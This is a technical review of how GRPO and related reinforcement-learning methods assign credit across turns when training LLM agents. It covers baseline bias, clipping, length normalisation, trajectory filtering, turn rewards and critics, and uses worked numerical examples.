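GRPO compares each trajectory's reward with the average reward of its group, whose trajectories all start from the same prompt. When each trajectory is a single response, the prompt is the only state that matters for this comparison. An agent's trajectories, however, reach different states once their first outputs differ. By turn 2 of the two-turn example, the agent has looked up the fact in half of the trajectories and will succeed in 90% of those. In the other half it has guessed and will succeed in 30%. The group's average reward of about 0.6 doesn't match the value of either state.

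Over many turns, GRPO's advantage estimates are biased, but the gradient used to train the model mostly is not. Several papers are therefore only partly right to conclude that GRPO is biased.

### What a trajectory's score contains

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split a trajectory's score into three parts. Write $s_0$ for the prompt, $h_t$ for the history before turn $t$, $a_t$ for the output at that turn and $R$ for the final reward. If the group is large, its average reward is close to $V(s_0)$, and

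$$R - V(s_0) = \underbrace{R - Q(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{downstream chance}} + \underbrace{A(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{true advantage}} + \underbrace{V(h_t) - V(s_0)}_{\text{upstream state effect}}.$$

Suppose the agent looks the fact up, answers hastily and succeeds. The trajectory's score is $1 - 0.6 = +0.40$. Luck accounts for $+0.15$ of this, because a hasty answer after a lookup succeeds only 85% of the time. The true advantage of answering hastily is $-0.05$. The remaining $+0.30$ comes from the lookup and should not be credited to the second turn.

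The luck averages out over many trajectories, but the upstream effect does not:

| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Average score against the group | True advantage of turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Careful | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Lookup | Hasty | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Guess | Careful | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Guess | Hasty | −0.35 | −0.05 |

The score is a badly biased estimate of the second turn's advantage, and it has the wrong sign in the two middle rows. Li and colleagues warn that this can reverse the policy update.

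### Why the gradient is still right

The gradient depends on how the actions available at the same state compare. After a lookup, careful answers outscore hasty ones by $0.35 - 0.25 = 0.10$, which is the true difference. The expected gradient is $0.25 \times 0.35 - 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, the same as the true advantages give. The update pushes both answers up, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so the careful answer gains probability and the hasty one loses it. After a guess, the update pushes both answers down, and the expected gradient is again 0.025.

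This works at every turn because the upstream effect is fixed before the model chooses $a_t$. The effect is therefore a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) state in *SeeUPO* that the group-relative advantage is biased in general, but the policy gradient built from it is not. They add that the gradient becomes biased if the objective discounts later rewards. Their proof compares an estimator that uses the undiscounted return with a target that uses the discounted one, so the estimator is still correct for the undiscounted objective.

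A single update can push the policy in the wrong direction, but the group baseline doesn't cause this. With rewards of 0 and 1, any baseline between 0 and 1 gives every success a positive score and every failure a negative one. Even with a perfect critic, the update would reinforce a hasty answer that happens to succeed, with a score of 0.1 instead of 0.4.

Mishra and colleagues make the strongest claim, that GRPO is "inherently a single-turn method" with a bias that grows linearly with each turn. Their expression for the bias at turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards already received plus $V(h_t) - V(s_0)$. These terms are all fixed before the model acts, so the bias adds nothing to the expected gradient, by the baseline rule they prove earlier in the paper. In the earlier variant where a lookup also earns a reward of 1, careful and hasty answers after a lookup average 0.85 and 0.75 above the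 group mean of 1.1, and the difference between them is still 0.10.

The linear growth is doubtful even for the advantage estimate. In a ten-turn task where every turn earns 1 point whatever the agent does, the agent at turn 6 has received 5 points and has 5 to come, compared with 10 to come at the start. The two parts of the expression are then $+5$ and $-5$, so the bias is zero. More generally, the expression averages to zero over trajectories at every turn, because $V(s_0)$ is by definition the expected total. With a single 0-or-1 reward at the end, the expression always lies between $-1$ and $+1$. Mishra and colleagues ran their experiments on school maths problems with one response each, so the results don't test the claim about turns.

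A little algebra shows why including each trajectory's own reward in the group average only rescales the gradient:

$$R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big( R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j \Big).$$

The average in the brackets is a valid baseline because it comes only from the other trajectories, which this trajectory's actions cannot affect. A baseline that depends on this trajectory's final length may not be valid, because the action may have influenced that length.

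### How clipping breaks the cancellation

All of this assumes that the algorithm computes the gradient with the policy that generated the data. If it reuses a batch after the policy has changed, subtracting a constant baseline still adds no bias without clipping. The importance ratio averages 1 over the old policy's samples whatever the new policy is, so the average of a constant times the ratio has zero gradient. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) includes this result for baselines that depend on the prompt, and adds that clipping changes it, because the baseline can change an advantage's sign and therefore which clipping limit applies.

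*One Act, Many Masks* (2026) isolates the effect by calculating the contributions of two responses with the same importance ratio and advantages of $+1$ and $-1$. Without clipping, their contributions cancel. If the ratio reaches 1.3 and the limit is 1.2, the positive response contributes a constant 1.2 and no longer has a gradient, while the negative one contributes $-1.3$ and still has a gradient that lowers its probability. This cannot happen at the first update on a batch, so it never occurred in the *DeepSeekMath* run, which made one update per batch.

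Hu, Fu and colleagues give an example that does not support their claim that the interaction can make the policy worse. In a task whose starting state is worth 0, they take a state worth 10 with two actions, a good one with a true advantage of 2 and a bad one with a true advantage of $-5$. Measured against the group average, these advantages become 12 and 5. Since both are positive, they conclude that PPO will raise the bad action's probability by up to 20%. But there are only two actions, so their probabilities cannot both rise. For the true advantages to average zero, the policy must choose the good action with probability $5/7$, or 0.71. With either pair of advantages, maximizing the clipped objective raises this probability to 0.86, where the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1.2, and lowers the bad action's probability from 0.29 to 0.14.

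Their general theorem has a similar gap. The proof that PPO improves the policy requires a certain penalty for changing the policy never to be negative, and they show that the group baseline can make it negative. The negative part is the upstream effect, which is constant at each state and so doesn't affect which policy maximizes the objective. There is a simple argument that no baseline can prevent improvement in this way. The clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped one, and the two are equal at the old policy. A new policy that raises the clipped objective must therefore also raise the unclipped one, and the size of that unclipped increase doesn't depend on the baseline. This argument assumes enough samples for averages to be accurate and covers only the states that the old policy visits, but PPO with perfect advantages has the same limits.

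What a shifted baseline can do is make the improvement much smaller. Consider a state in which the agent usually takes an action that succeeds 30% of the time, and in one case out of ten takes one that succeeds 90% of the time. The state's value is 0.36. Suppose the group's average is only 0.20, because most trajectories have ended up in worse states. Treat each action as a single token, set $\epsilon = 0.2$, and maximize the clipped objective on a large batch:

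| Baseline | Probability of the better action | Success rate from this state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| The state's own value, 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| The group average, 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Both baselines give the same gradient until the better action's probability reaches 0.12. At that point its ratio is 1.2 and its successes stop contributing, so further progress has to come from lowering the probability of the usual action. Measured against the state's own value, the usual action scores $0.30 - 0.36 = -0.06$ on average, so the updates keep lowering its probability and the better action's probability rises. Measured against the group average, the usual action scores $+0.10$, so the updates raise its probability. With the group average, if a large step had already carried the better action to 0.15, the next step on the same batch would lower that probability.

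The harm in this example occurs in states that are better than the starting state. A baseline above the state's own value would have let the better action reach 0.28 as well. The example is also a worst case, because a run with one to four gradient steps per batch may not get near the maximum, and every ratio starts at 1 again in the next batch. Clipping against the wrong baseline slows learning, sometimes a lot, but it is a weaker objection to GRPO than a gradient that points the wrong way.

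### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The divisor is the same for every turn of every trajectory in the group, so careful and hasty answers still compare the same way, though the division changes how much each task counts.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is exact for any group size. Let $v$ be the agent's success rate on a task, and let $w$ be the average score of a successful trajectory minus the average score of a failed one. The score depends on the trajectory only through its reward, and the gradients of the success and failure rates are $\nabla_\theta v$ and $-\nabla_\theta v$, so the expected gradient from that task is

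$$w\, \nabla_\theta v.$$

Subtracting the group average gives every task the same weight, $w = (G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation as well gives $w = 1/\sqrt{v(1-v)}$ in a very large group, which is 2 for a task that succeeds half the time and about 10 for one that succeeds 99% or 1% of the time. One extra percentage point of success on either of those extreme tasks then counts as much as five on the task that succeeds half the time.

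The distortion is much milder in small groups. With eight trajectories, $w$ is about 1.9 at a success rate of 50% and 2.6 at 1% or 99%, so a task at either extreme counts only 1.4 times as much as a task at 50%. With partial credit instead of rewards of 0 and 1, the formula no longer holds exactly, and the division can also change the direction of a task's gradient.

This happens with single responses too, although agent training may be affected more if its tasks range from a single easy lookup to long jobs that almost always fail. Hu, Fu and colleagues recommend using one standard deviation for the whole batch, which scales every task equally. That seems sensible if the goal is to maximize the average success rate, but someone who wants to emphasize rare successes might prefer the original scaling.

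### The bias in small groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different bias, without considering intermediate states. It compares the group-relative score, $R_i$ minus the group average, with $R_i - v$, where $v$ is the task's true success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues note that the average error over all groups is zero. The bias appears only in mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure.

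For a task with a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, 43% of groups contain no success at all. Among groups with both successes and failures, the average success rate is about 18%. It is never below one in eight, so the baseline is always higher than the true rate of 10%. The average advantage is therefore 0.79 instead of 0.90 for a success, and $-0.17$ instead of $-0.10$ for a failure. For easy tasks the baseline is too low, and failures receive too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

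None of this changes the direction of the expected gradient, which remains $7/8$ of the true one. The excluded groups have scores of zero throughout, so they contribute nothing to the sum. The low score for successes on the hard task also reflects the factor $(G-1)/G$, since $7/8 \times 0.90 = 0.79$. The weights would change if the training code retried the same task until it got a mixed group. The hard task would then count about 1.7 times as much as one with a success rate of 50%.

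Yang and colleagues propose adjusting each score according to the task's difficulty and the model's progress so far, and report better results on five maths benchmarks. The results are reasonable evidence that changing the weights helps, but they aren't evidence that GRPO's expected gradient pointed in the wrong direction.

### Noise, and groups that teach nothing

An unbiased gradient estimate can still be noisy. In the two-turn example, suppose the same parameter sets the probability of a careful answer after either a lookup or a guess. The standard error equals the expected gradient at 95 trajectories if the baseline is the group average, and at 59 if it is each state's own value. The upstream effect accounts for the whole difference. It cancels on average, but it shifts the advantage estimate on each trajectory by up to 0.3 in either direction, while the true advantages are only 0.05.

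A two-turn example understates the problem, because most turns in a long task are routine, as Pernot and Retault (2026) point out in *Drowning in Routine*. A coding agent that has decided to look at the failing tests can run the whole suite, run one test or open a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug hardly changes. The true advantage on such a turn is close to zero, so with a perfect critic the turn would get almost no update. GRPO instead raises or lowers the probability of the chosen action according to the trajectory's score, and these updates cancel only over many trajectories.

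Pernot and Retault call the fraction of turns that affect the return the *decision density*. If the number of important turns stays fixed while routine ones accumulate, the signal-to-noise ratio with a perfect critic, divided by GRPO's, grows like one over the square root of the density. Going from one important turn in two to one in a hundred multiplies GRPO's disadvantage by about 7, so it needs 50 times as many trajectories for the same relative precision. In an artificial environment where they could set the density exactly, this law accounted for 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range.

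That is the most a critic could gain. Real critics make errors, and the gain stops growing once the variance of those errors exceeds the decision density. The noise also shrinks if the model becomes nearly deterministic on routine turns, as it may late in training. Methods that compare actions from matching states reduce the noise without a critic, but they have to find or generate those states.

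Larger groups also help, with diminishing returns. Mishra and colleagues found that the gradients from a group's responses amounted to roughly two independent directions whether the group had two, four or eight members. Models trained with larger groups still learned faster, because more responses give a more accurate estimate of those directions.

When every trajectory in a group has the same outcome, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, however much compute it took to generate. An agent that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task will fail every attempt in a group of eight 85% of the time. A perfect critic could still let the agent learn from some of these failures, for instance by penalizing the turn where a promising attempt went wrong.

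Giving failed attempts partial credit may not help much by itself. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated apps in which a program checks the final state. One comparison method increased each trajectory's reward by half the fraction of checks it passed, so two failures could receive different rewards. Across three model sizes and two test sets, this method beat ordinary GRPO in four comparisons and lost in two. The differences were all less than two percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was as high as four points. Ma and colleagues got consistent improvements only when they also credited the progress to the turns that made it.

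## Averaging and filtering trajectories of different lengths

A baseline drops out of the expected gradient because it does not depend on the output being scored. The length of a trajectory depends partly on the agent's actions, since an agent can stop early, retry a failed command or continue until the software cuts it off. If a weight, baseline or filter depends on that length, training may maximize something other than the expected reward.

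### Dividing by length

GRPO divides each trajectory's loss by $L$, the number of tokens the model wrote in it. Take a fixed baseline $b$ and run the log-derivative trick backwards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ \frac{R-b}{L}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \Big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ \frac{R-b}{L} \Big].$$

The update therefore performs gradient ascent on the expected value of (reward − baseline)/length. This favors short successes over long ones and long failures over short ones. The baseline also changes the expected gradient, because $b/L$ depends on the trajectory's length, which the agent's actions affect.

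Suppose a coding agent has two ways to fix a bug, and all turns have the same number of tokens. Planning takes four turns and works 60% of the time. A quick patch works in one turn 40% of the time, and otherwise the agent retries in vain until turn 10. If the agent picks each approach half the time, its success rate is 0.5. With that as the baseline, and length measured in turns:

| Approach | Success rate | Average of $R-b$ | Average of $(R-b)/L$ |
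|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.025 |
| Quick patch | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.17 |

The quick patch has the higher value in the last column for any baseline between 0 and 1. Training would lead the agent to use it every time, and success would fall to 40% when it could have risen to 60%. This happens because trajectory length is linked to outcome. If each approach took a fixed number of turns whether or not it worked, only an approach with above-average success would get a positive score.

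*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this bias for single responses and proposes Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Five open-source versions of PPO also divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging ended up giving longer wrong answers than right ones.

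*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this effect matters little in GRPO, because successes and failures contribute about equally to each update and pull length in opposite directions. Agents could be more affected if their failures are many times longer than their successes.

The argument for dividing by length is that long trajectories give noisier gradients. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 responses to one maths question and found that the variance of the gradient grew roughly in proportion to length. Under that assumption, weights of $1/L$ give the least noise relative to the size of the gradient. The paper proposes weights proportional to $1/L^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, rescaled so that the weights in every group have the same sum. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 375 steps to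 reach the accuracy that the comparison method reached in 1,000.

He and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but their proof treats lengths as given in advance and assumes that each trajectory's gradient averages to $\nabla_\theta J$ whatever its length. This is false if long trajectories are mostly failures. At $\alpha = 1$, the weights within a group are GRPO's weights times a common factor, so the agent in the example would still learn to prefer the quick patch. Faster training may well be worth this bias.

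Shen and colleagues note that dividing by a constant restores the original objective exactly but makes the gradients noisier. The token mean, which divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the batch, comes close to restoring it because one trajectory barely affects the total in a large batch. The token mean is the default in verl, a widely used training library. According to its documentation, GRPO's per-trajectory averaging may be unstable for long reasoning. This is the opposite of what He and colleagues conclude, so it is unclear which kind of averaging is more stable.

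### Counting a trajectory once per turn

Some agent software stores every turn as a separate row of training data and copies the trajectory's final reward onto each row. If the code then averages over rows, a trajectory with $S_i$ turns counts $S_i$ times in the baseline:

$$\mu_{\text{turn}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i R_i}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses this average and finds it in the released code of Microsoft's Agent Lightning framework and several research projects. In a group with a one-turn success and a three-turn failure, the rows hold rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the baseline is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the advantages are $+0.75$ and $-0.25$ instead of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$.

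This baseline depends on the agent's actions. If the failing agent had given up after one turn, the baseline would have been 0.5 and its advantage $-0.5$. Wasting two more turns halves that penalty. The effect shrinks as groups grow. In a group of eight with four one-turn successes and three other one-turn failures, the same two wasted turns lower the baseline from 0.5 to 0.4. In a group of 64, half of them successes, they lower it only to about 0.485. In a very large group, the turn-weighted average is effectively constant, and a constant baseline does not change the expected gradient.

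The turn-weighted average may even be a good constant. The constant that minimizes noise is the average reward weighted by the squared size of each trajectory's gradient, which equals the turn-weighted average if that squared size grows in proportion to the number of turns. This could explain why *Add trajectory-level deduplication for GRPO advantage normalization* (zzjweb, 2026), a proposed change to Agent Lightning's code, describes the per-turn average as "more stable". The change keeps that average as the default but lets developers count each trajectory once.

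Counting each trajectory once restores the original objective, apart from a harmless factor of $(G-1)/G$. asyncwebrl's *Algorithm Design* describes code that does this by picking one row per episode before averaging. A developer who wants the lower noise of the turn-weighted average could instead compute it for each trajectory from the others in the group, so that the trajectory's own length cannot affect it.

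*A²TGPO* (2026) compares each turn only with turns at the same position in other trajectories. This is valid because an agent's output at turn 6 cannot change whether it reached turn 6, but few trajectories may be left to compare at late turns. *GRPO without the maths* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai stopped using group averages for GLM-5.2. Its software split very long attempts into pieces, and attempts at the same prompt yielded different numbers of pieces, so the company switched to PPO with a critic.

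### Do failures teach agents to avoid tools?

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* mainly tries to explain why tool-using agents often improve early in training and then get worse. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained to solve maths problems with Python, using the turn-weighted baseline and the token mean. Its validation accuracy peaked at 39.0% after 200 steps and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. On average, 69% of calls ran successfully before the peak and 48% after it. The average number of calls rose from 1.1 to 2.0 in failed trajectories but stayed close to 1.1 in successful ones.

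Retries account for much of this difference. The trained model made another call in the next turn 89% of the time after an error in the first call, compared with 12% after a success. A failed trajectory therefore accumulates calls, and all of them get a negative advantage, including those that ran correctly. The sum of the advantages over all tool-call tokens was negative in 81% of batches. Weighting every trajectory equally would have reduced that to 8%, so the paper attributes the negative sums partly to the token mean.

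That diagnosis is doubtful. The policy gradient requires equal weight for every token, and the equal-trajectory version departs from this by dividing by length. The decline in accuracy is real, but a negative sum doesn't establish its cause, because the expected update can favour tool use even when the sum is negative. Suppose that after an error the agent succeeds 20% of the time if it retries and never if it gives up. With a baseline of 0.5, retrying scores $-0.3$ on average and giving up scores $-0.5$, so the update favours retrying. The turn-weighted baseline also reduces the penalty on failing turns. In the two-trajectory example, the three failing turns get a total of $-0.75$, compared with $-1.5$ under an ordinary average.

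The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts:

- *Advantage Projection* checks the average advantage of the tool-call tokens for each prompt. If it is negative, the same amount is added to every such token to bring the average up to zero.
- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of attempts with and without tools on the same prompt, and adjusts the tokens that open a tool call or an answer accordingly.
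- *Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from successful trajectories and trains the model to reproduce them.

The scores below are average accuracies on six maths benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | GRPO with turn-weighted baseline | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.0 |

On a simulated shopping site, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one of the three parts lowered that model's score on the maths benchmarks by about three points. The gains are consistent, but they come from small models and single training runs. Dr. GRPO scored 29.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, barely above the baseline's 28.6%. This result is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by length, because the token mean had already given every token in a batch the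 same weight.

TACA does not restore the original objective, because it adds a bonus for using tools. Inside a tool call, every possible next token gets the added amount, so it largely cancels, as a baseline would. But when the model chooses between calling a tool and answering, only the call gets it. Over the first 100 training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used a tool in 76% of attempts with TACA and in 1.5% with ReTool, an earlier method, while training accuracy was about the same (48% and 49%). Such a bonus can be useful if tools only help after the model has practiced using them.

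### Throwing away bad trajectories

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removes a trajectory from the update, by masking its entire loss, if any of its turns is a *void turn*. A void turn is an output with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, such as half a program or repetitive text.

The purpose is to prevent sudden explosions in the size of the gradient. Tool output often looks unlike the text a model learned from, so the model's next turn may contain tokens to which it gave very low probabilities. These tokens go back into the context, and later turns become stranger still. Xue and colleagues show that, for a sampled token $c$, the gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores has a size proportional to

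$$\rho\, |\hat{A}|\, \sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \textstyle\sum_j P(j)^2},$$

where $P$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $\rho$ is the importance ratio. The square root is about 0.014 if the model chose a token with probability 0.99 and was nearly sure of it. It approaches 1.41 if the model was nearly sure of some other token. That is a hundredfold difference but still a bounded one. The ratio has no bound when the advantage is negative, because PPO's clipping doesn't apply when the ratio rises. If a token's probability goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand between updates, its ratio is 100.

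They trained Qwen2.5-7B, without any demonstrations, to solve maths problems in up to five turns and later up to ten. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a competition, and MATH500, an easier set:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the trajectory | 26.1 | 77.3 |
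| SimpleTIR | 50.5 | 88.4 |

This effect is very large, especially since the other methods' scores are the best they reached in 1,000 steps. It did not appear in the comparison in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SimpleTIR scored 27.5% and GRPO with the turn-weighted baseline scored 28.6%. On the 3-billion-parameter model, they scored 39.7% and 39.9%. Those models had already learned to follow instructions, and the training code ignored negative updates once a token's ratio passed 3, so there may have been no explosion to prevent.

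Filtering by outcome changes the objective. Let $\kappa$ be the share of trajectories without a void turn and $u$ the success rate among them, and suppose that trajectories with a void turn always fail. The true success rate is $\kappa u$. In a large group, and ignoring the standard deviation, the expected gradients are:

| Treatment of void trajectories | Expected gradient |
|---|---|
| Keep them as failures | $\kappa \nabla u + u \nabla \kappa$ |
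| Drop them, with a baseline from all trajectories | $\kappa \nabla u + (1-\kappa)\, u \nabla \kappa$ |
| Drop them, with a baseline from the remaining ones | $\kappa \nabla u$ |

The $\nabla\kappa$ term trains the agent to avoid void turns. If 10% of trajectories contain a void turn, dropping those trajectories either reduces this term to a tenth of its size or removes it.

For instance, suppose one strategy never produces a void turn and succeeds 60% of the time. A second produces a void turn in half of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of the rest, or 40% overall. An agent that starts out using each equally often will drift toward the second, worse strategy with either baseline. Its true success rate will fall from 50% toward 40%, but a developer who monitors only the trajectories left after filtering will see success rise from 67% toward 80%.

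*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) states the general rule, in discussing a related mask, that masking based on what the model sampled removes terms from the gradient and cannot count as a baseline. It is safer to keep or drop all of a prompt's samples together, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) defines filters that do this based on a statistic of the group. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the statistic depends only on the rewards, such a filter changes each task's weight but not the direction of its gradient.

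Keeping void trajectories as failures restores the objective, but the explosions may then return, and an exact gradient is of little use if training collapses. Limiting the ratio for negative advantages, or making one update per batch so that every ratio is 1, addresses the cause more directly. Limiting the ratio introduces some bias, but it doesn't exempt a whole class of failures from penalty.

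### Running out of turns

Training software usually stops an agent after a fixed number of turns. If the same limit applies when people use the agent, an unfinished task is a failure and a reward of 0 is correct. The number of turns left is then part of the state, and the agent needs to know it. For example, the prompts in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* include the number of turns already taken.

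If the limit exists only to save compute, a reward of 0 is wrong. Suppose the software stops an agent at turn 10, after the agent has found a bug that it would go on to fix 70% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5, counting the cut as a failure gives the trajectory a score of $-0.5$, so training discourages the ten turns that found the bug. *Bootstrapping* instead adds the estimated value of the last state in place of the missing rewards. The score is then $0.7 - 0.5 = +0.2$, so training reinforces those turns.

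Bootstrapping restores the original objective only if the value estimate is accurate. The critic has no data from after the limit, so it must extrapolate from similar situations at earlier turns. GRPO has no critic to bootstrap from. It could in principle let a random quarter of the cut trajectories run to completion, count each of them four times and drop the other cut trajectories. The resulting average is unbiased because chance, not the agent's behaviour, decides which trajectories continue, but this method adds noise and uses more compute.

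Developers often drop every cut trajectory instead, which has the same effect as dropping those with void turns. *EasyPPO* (2026) analyzes this for PPO. If both the policy and the critic are trained without cut trajectories, training maximizes the reward among trajectories that finish in time but gives the policy no incentive to finish. If only the critic trains on them, its lower value estimates still give the policy some incentive to finish.

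## Ways of assigning credit to single turns

GRPO gives every turn in a trajectory the same score, which is correct on average but noisy when only a few turns matter. Several methods score turns separately to reduce this noise. The agent still learns to maximize the expected reward if a method only estimates the true advantage more accurately, but it may learn to maximize something else if the method adds its own rewards.

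### Rewards for useful turns

A developer can simply reward useful steps. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions in two turns, a Wikipedia search followed by an answer. A working search call earned 0.2 points, and search results that contained the answer earned another 0.5. A correct final answer earned 1, and correct formatting 0.2. Their method, MT-GRPO, compares each turn's rewards across the group separately. In a task with $K$ turns, turn $k$ gets the score

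$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O,$$

where $A^I_l$ is the GRPO score computed from turn $l$'s reward alone, $A^O$ is the same for the final reward, and $\alpha$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Like return-to-go, the score leaves out rewards from before turn $k$.

The model trained with MT-GRPO answered 50.1% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for the model trained with GRPO on the sum of the rewards. The GRPO run that used only the final reward failed, since its model never made a working search call. That model scored 0%, below the untrained model's 4.7%.

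Unlike the summed version, MT-GRPO leaves out earlier rewards and standardizes each turn separately. Only the second change alters the objective. Suppose half of the search calls work and half of the answers are correct. In the sum, a working call is worth 0.2 and a correct answer is worth 1. After each reward is divided by its own standard deviation, both are worth 2, so a working call counts as much as a correct answer.

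MT-PPO, the PPO version, attaches each turn's reward to the turn's last token. A 120-billion-parameter judge model with access to the reference answer scores each search. It gives 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.3 for relevant results, and subtracts 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one. A correctly formatted search with relevant results therefore earns 0.3 if it is the first search, 0.2 if it is the second and 0.1 if it is the third.

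This can change which policy is best. Suppose one search finds the answer, and an agent that then replies immediately is right 90% of the time. Its expected return is $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$. Another agent repeats the search twice, gets confused by the extra text and is right only 70% of the time. If the judge counts the repeats as relevant, its expected return is $0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3$, so training favours the worse agent. The rubric allows this outcome, although Wei and colleagues did not see it happen and report that the penalty reduced unnecessary searches.

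*Potential-based shaping*, a technique from 1999, removes the problem. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the history, called a potential, and sets the extra reward at turn $t$ to

$$F_t = \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t),$$

with $\Phi = 0$ once the task ends. (With a discount factor $\gamma$, the first term becomes $\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1})$.) In the search example, let $\Phi$ be 0.3 once the results contain the answer and 0 before that. The first useful search then earns 0.3, repeats earn nothing, and ending the task costs 0.3. The extra rewards cancel over the trajectory, so the expected returns are 0.9 and 0.7 again, and the better agent comes out ahead.

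From turn $t$ onward, the extra rewards cancel to leave $-\Phi(h_t)$, which the action at turn $t$ cannot change. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a baseline. It reduces noise if $\Phi$ is close to the true value $V$, without changing the expected gradient. The cancellation fails if the code standardizes each turn's rewards separately, as MT-GRPO does, or if each turn receives only its own reward.

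The evidence for turn rewards is mixed. On seven sets of questions, MT-PPO got 44.7% right and PPO with only the final reward got 43.2%, a relative improvement that Wei and colleagues give as about 3.5%. They also tried cutting trajectories into separate prompts and scoring each turn by its own reward. The score fell to 29.3% even though the turn rewards were high, as expected when the gradient omits a turn's later consequences. But this omission may not explain the whole drop. Separate prompts with only the final reward also did badly, at 33.5%, and the separate-prompt runs used different training code.

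In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model solved 65.6% of puzzles when rewards arrived after each turn and 50.8% when the same rewards arrived together at the end. The total reward was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from credit assignment.

Some methods change the objective more deliberately. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) give a failed attempt up to 0.5 points for writing code similar to that of successful attempts in its group, so a near-copy with one fatal error can earn almost half the full reward. The method also discounts later rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.3% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 49.8% when trained with GRPO. On two of the five, however, both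 trained models scored lower than the original model did without tools.

### Critics

A critic learns to predict the final reward, so it needs no extra rewards. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early method of this kind for language models, uses a critic that evaluates whole turns and has two parts. One part estimates $Q(s,a)$ by matching the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The other estimates $V(s)$ by averaging $Q$ over fresh outputs from the current policy, which lets the critic learn from old conversations. Ordinary single-turn training then uses the estimated advantage as the reward for each response. Iterative PPO later did much the same with $Q$.

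Zhou, Zanette and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as methods that use only fresh data, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, ArCHer requires training two more language models. Its gradient is approximate even with a perfect critic, because the policy trains on stored histories that it may no longer reach.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) keeps PPO's fresh data but also moves the critic to the level of turns. Li, Zhou and colleagues have the critic predict a value only at the end of each environment reply, just before the model writes, whereas ordinary PPO predicts one at every token. In a two-turn task without discounting, the advantages are

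$$A_1 = V(h_2) - V(h_1) + \lambda\,\big(R - V(h_2)\big), \qquad A_2 = R - V(h_2),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the first turn's score depends on the actual outcome. With a perfect critic and $\lambda = 0$, the scores in the two-turn example are:

| Trajectory | GRPO, both turns | Critic, turn 1 | Critic, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, then success | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
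| Lookup, then failure | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Guess, then success | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Guess, then failure | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The GRPO column assumes a large group and no division by the standard deviation. The lookup now gets $+0.3$ whether or not the answer is right. After a lookup, a careful answer gets $0.95 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 0.9 = +0.05$ on average, which is its true advantage.

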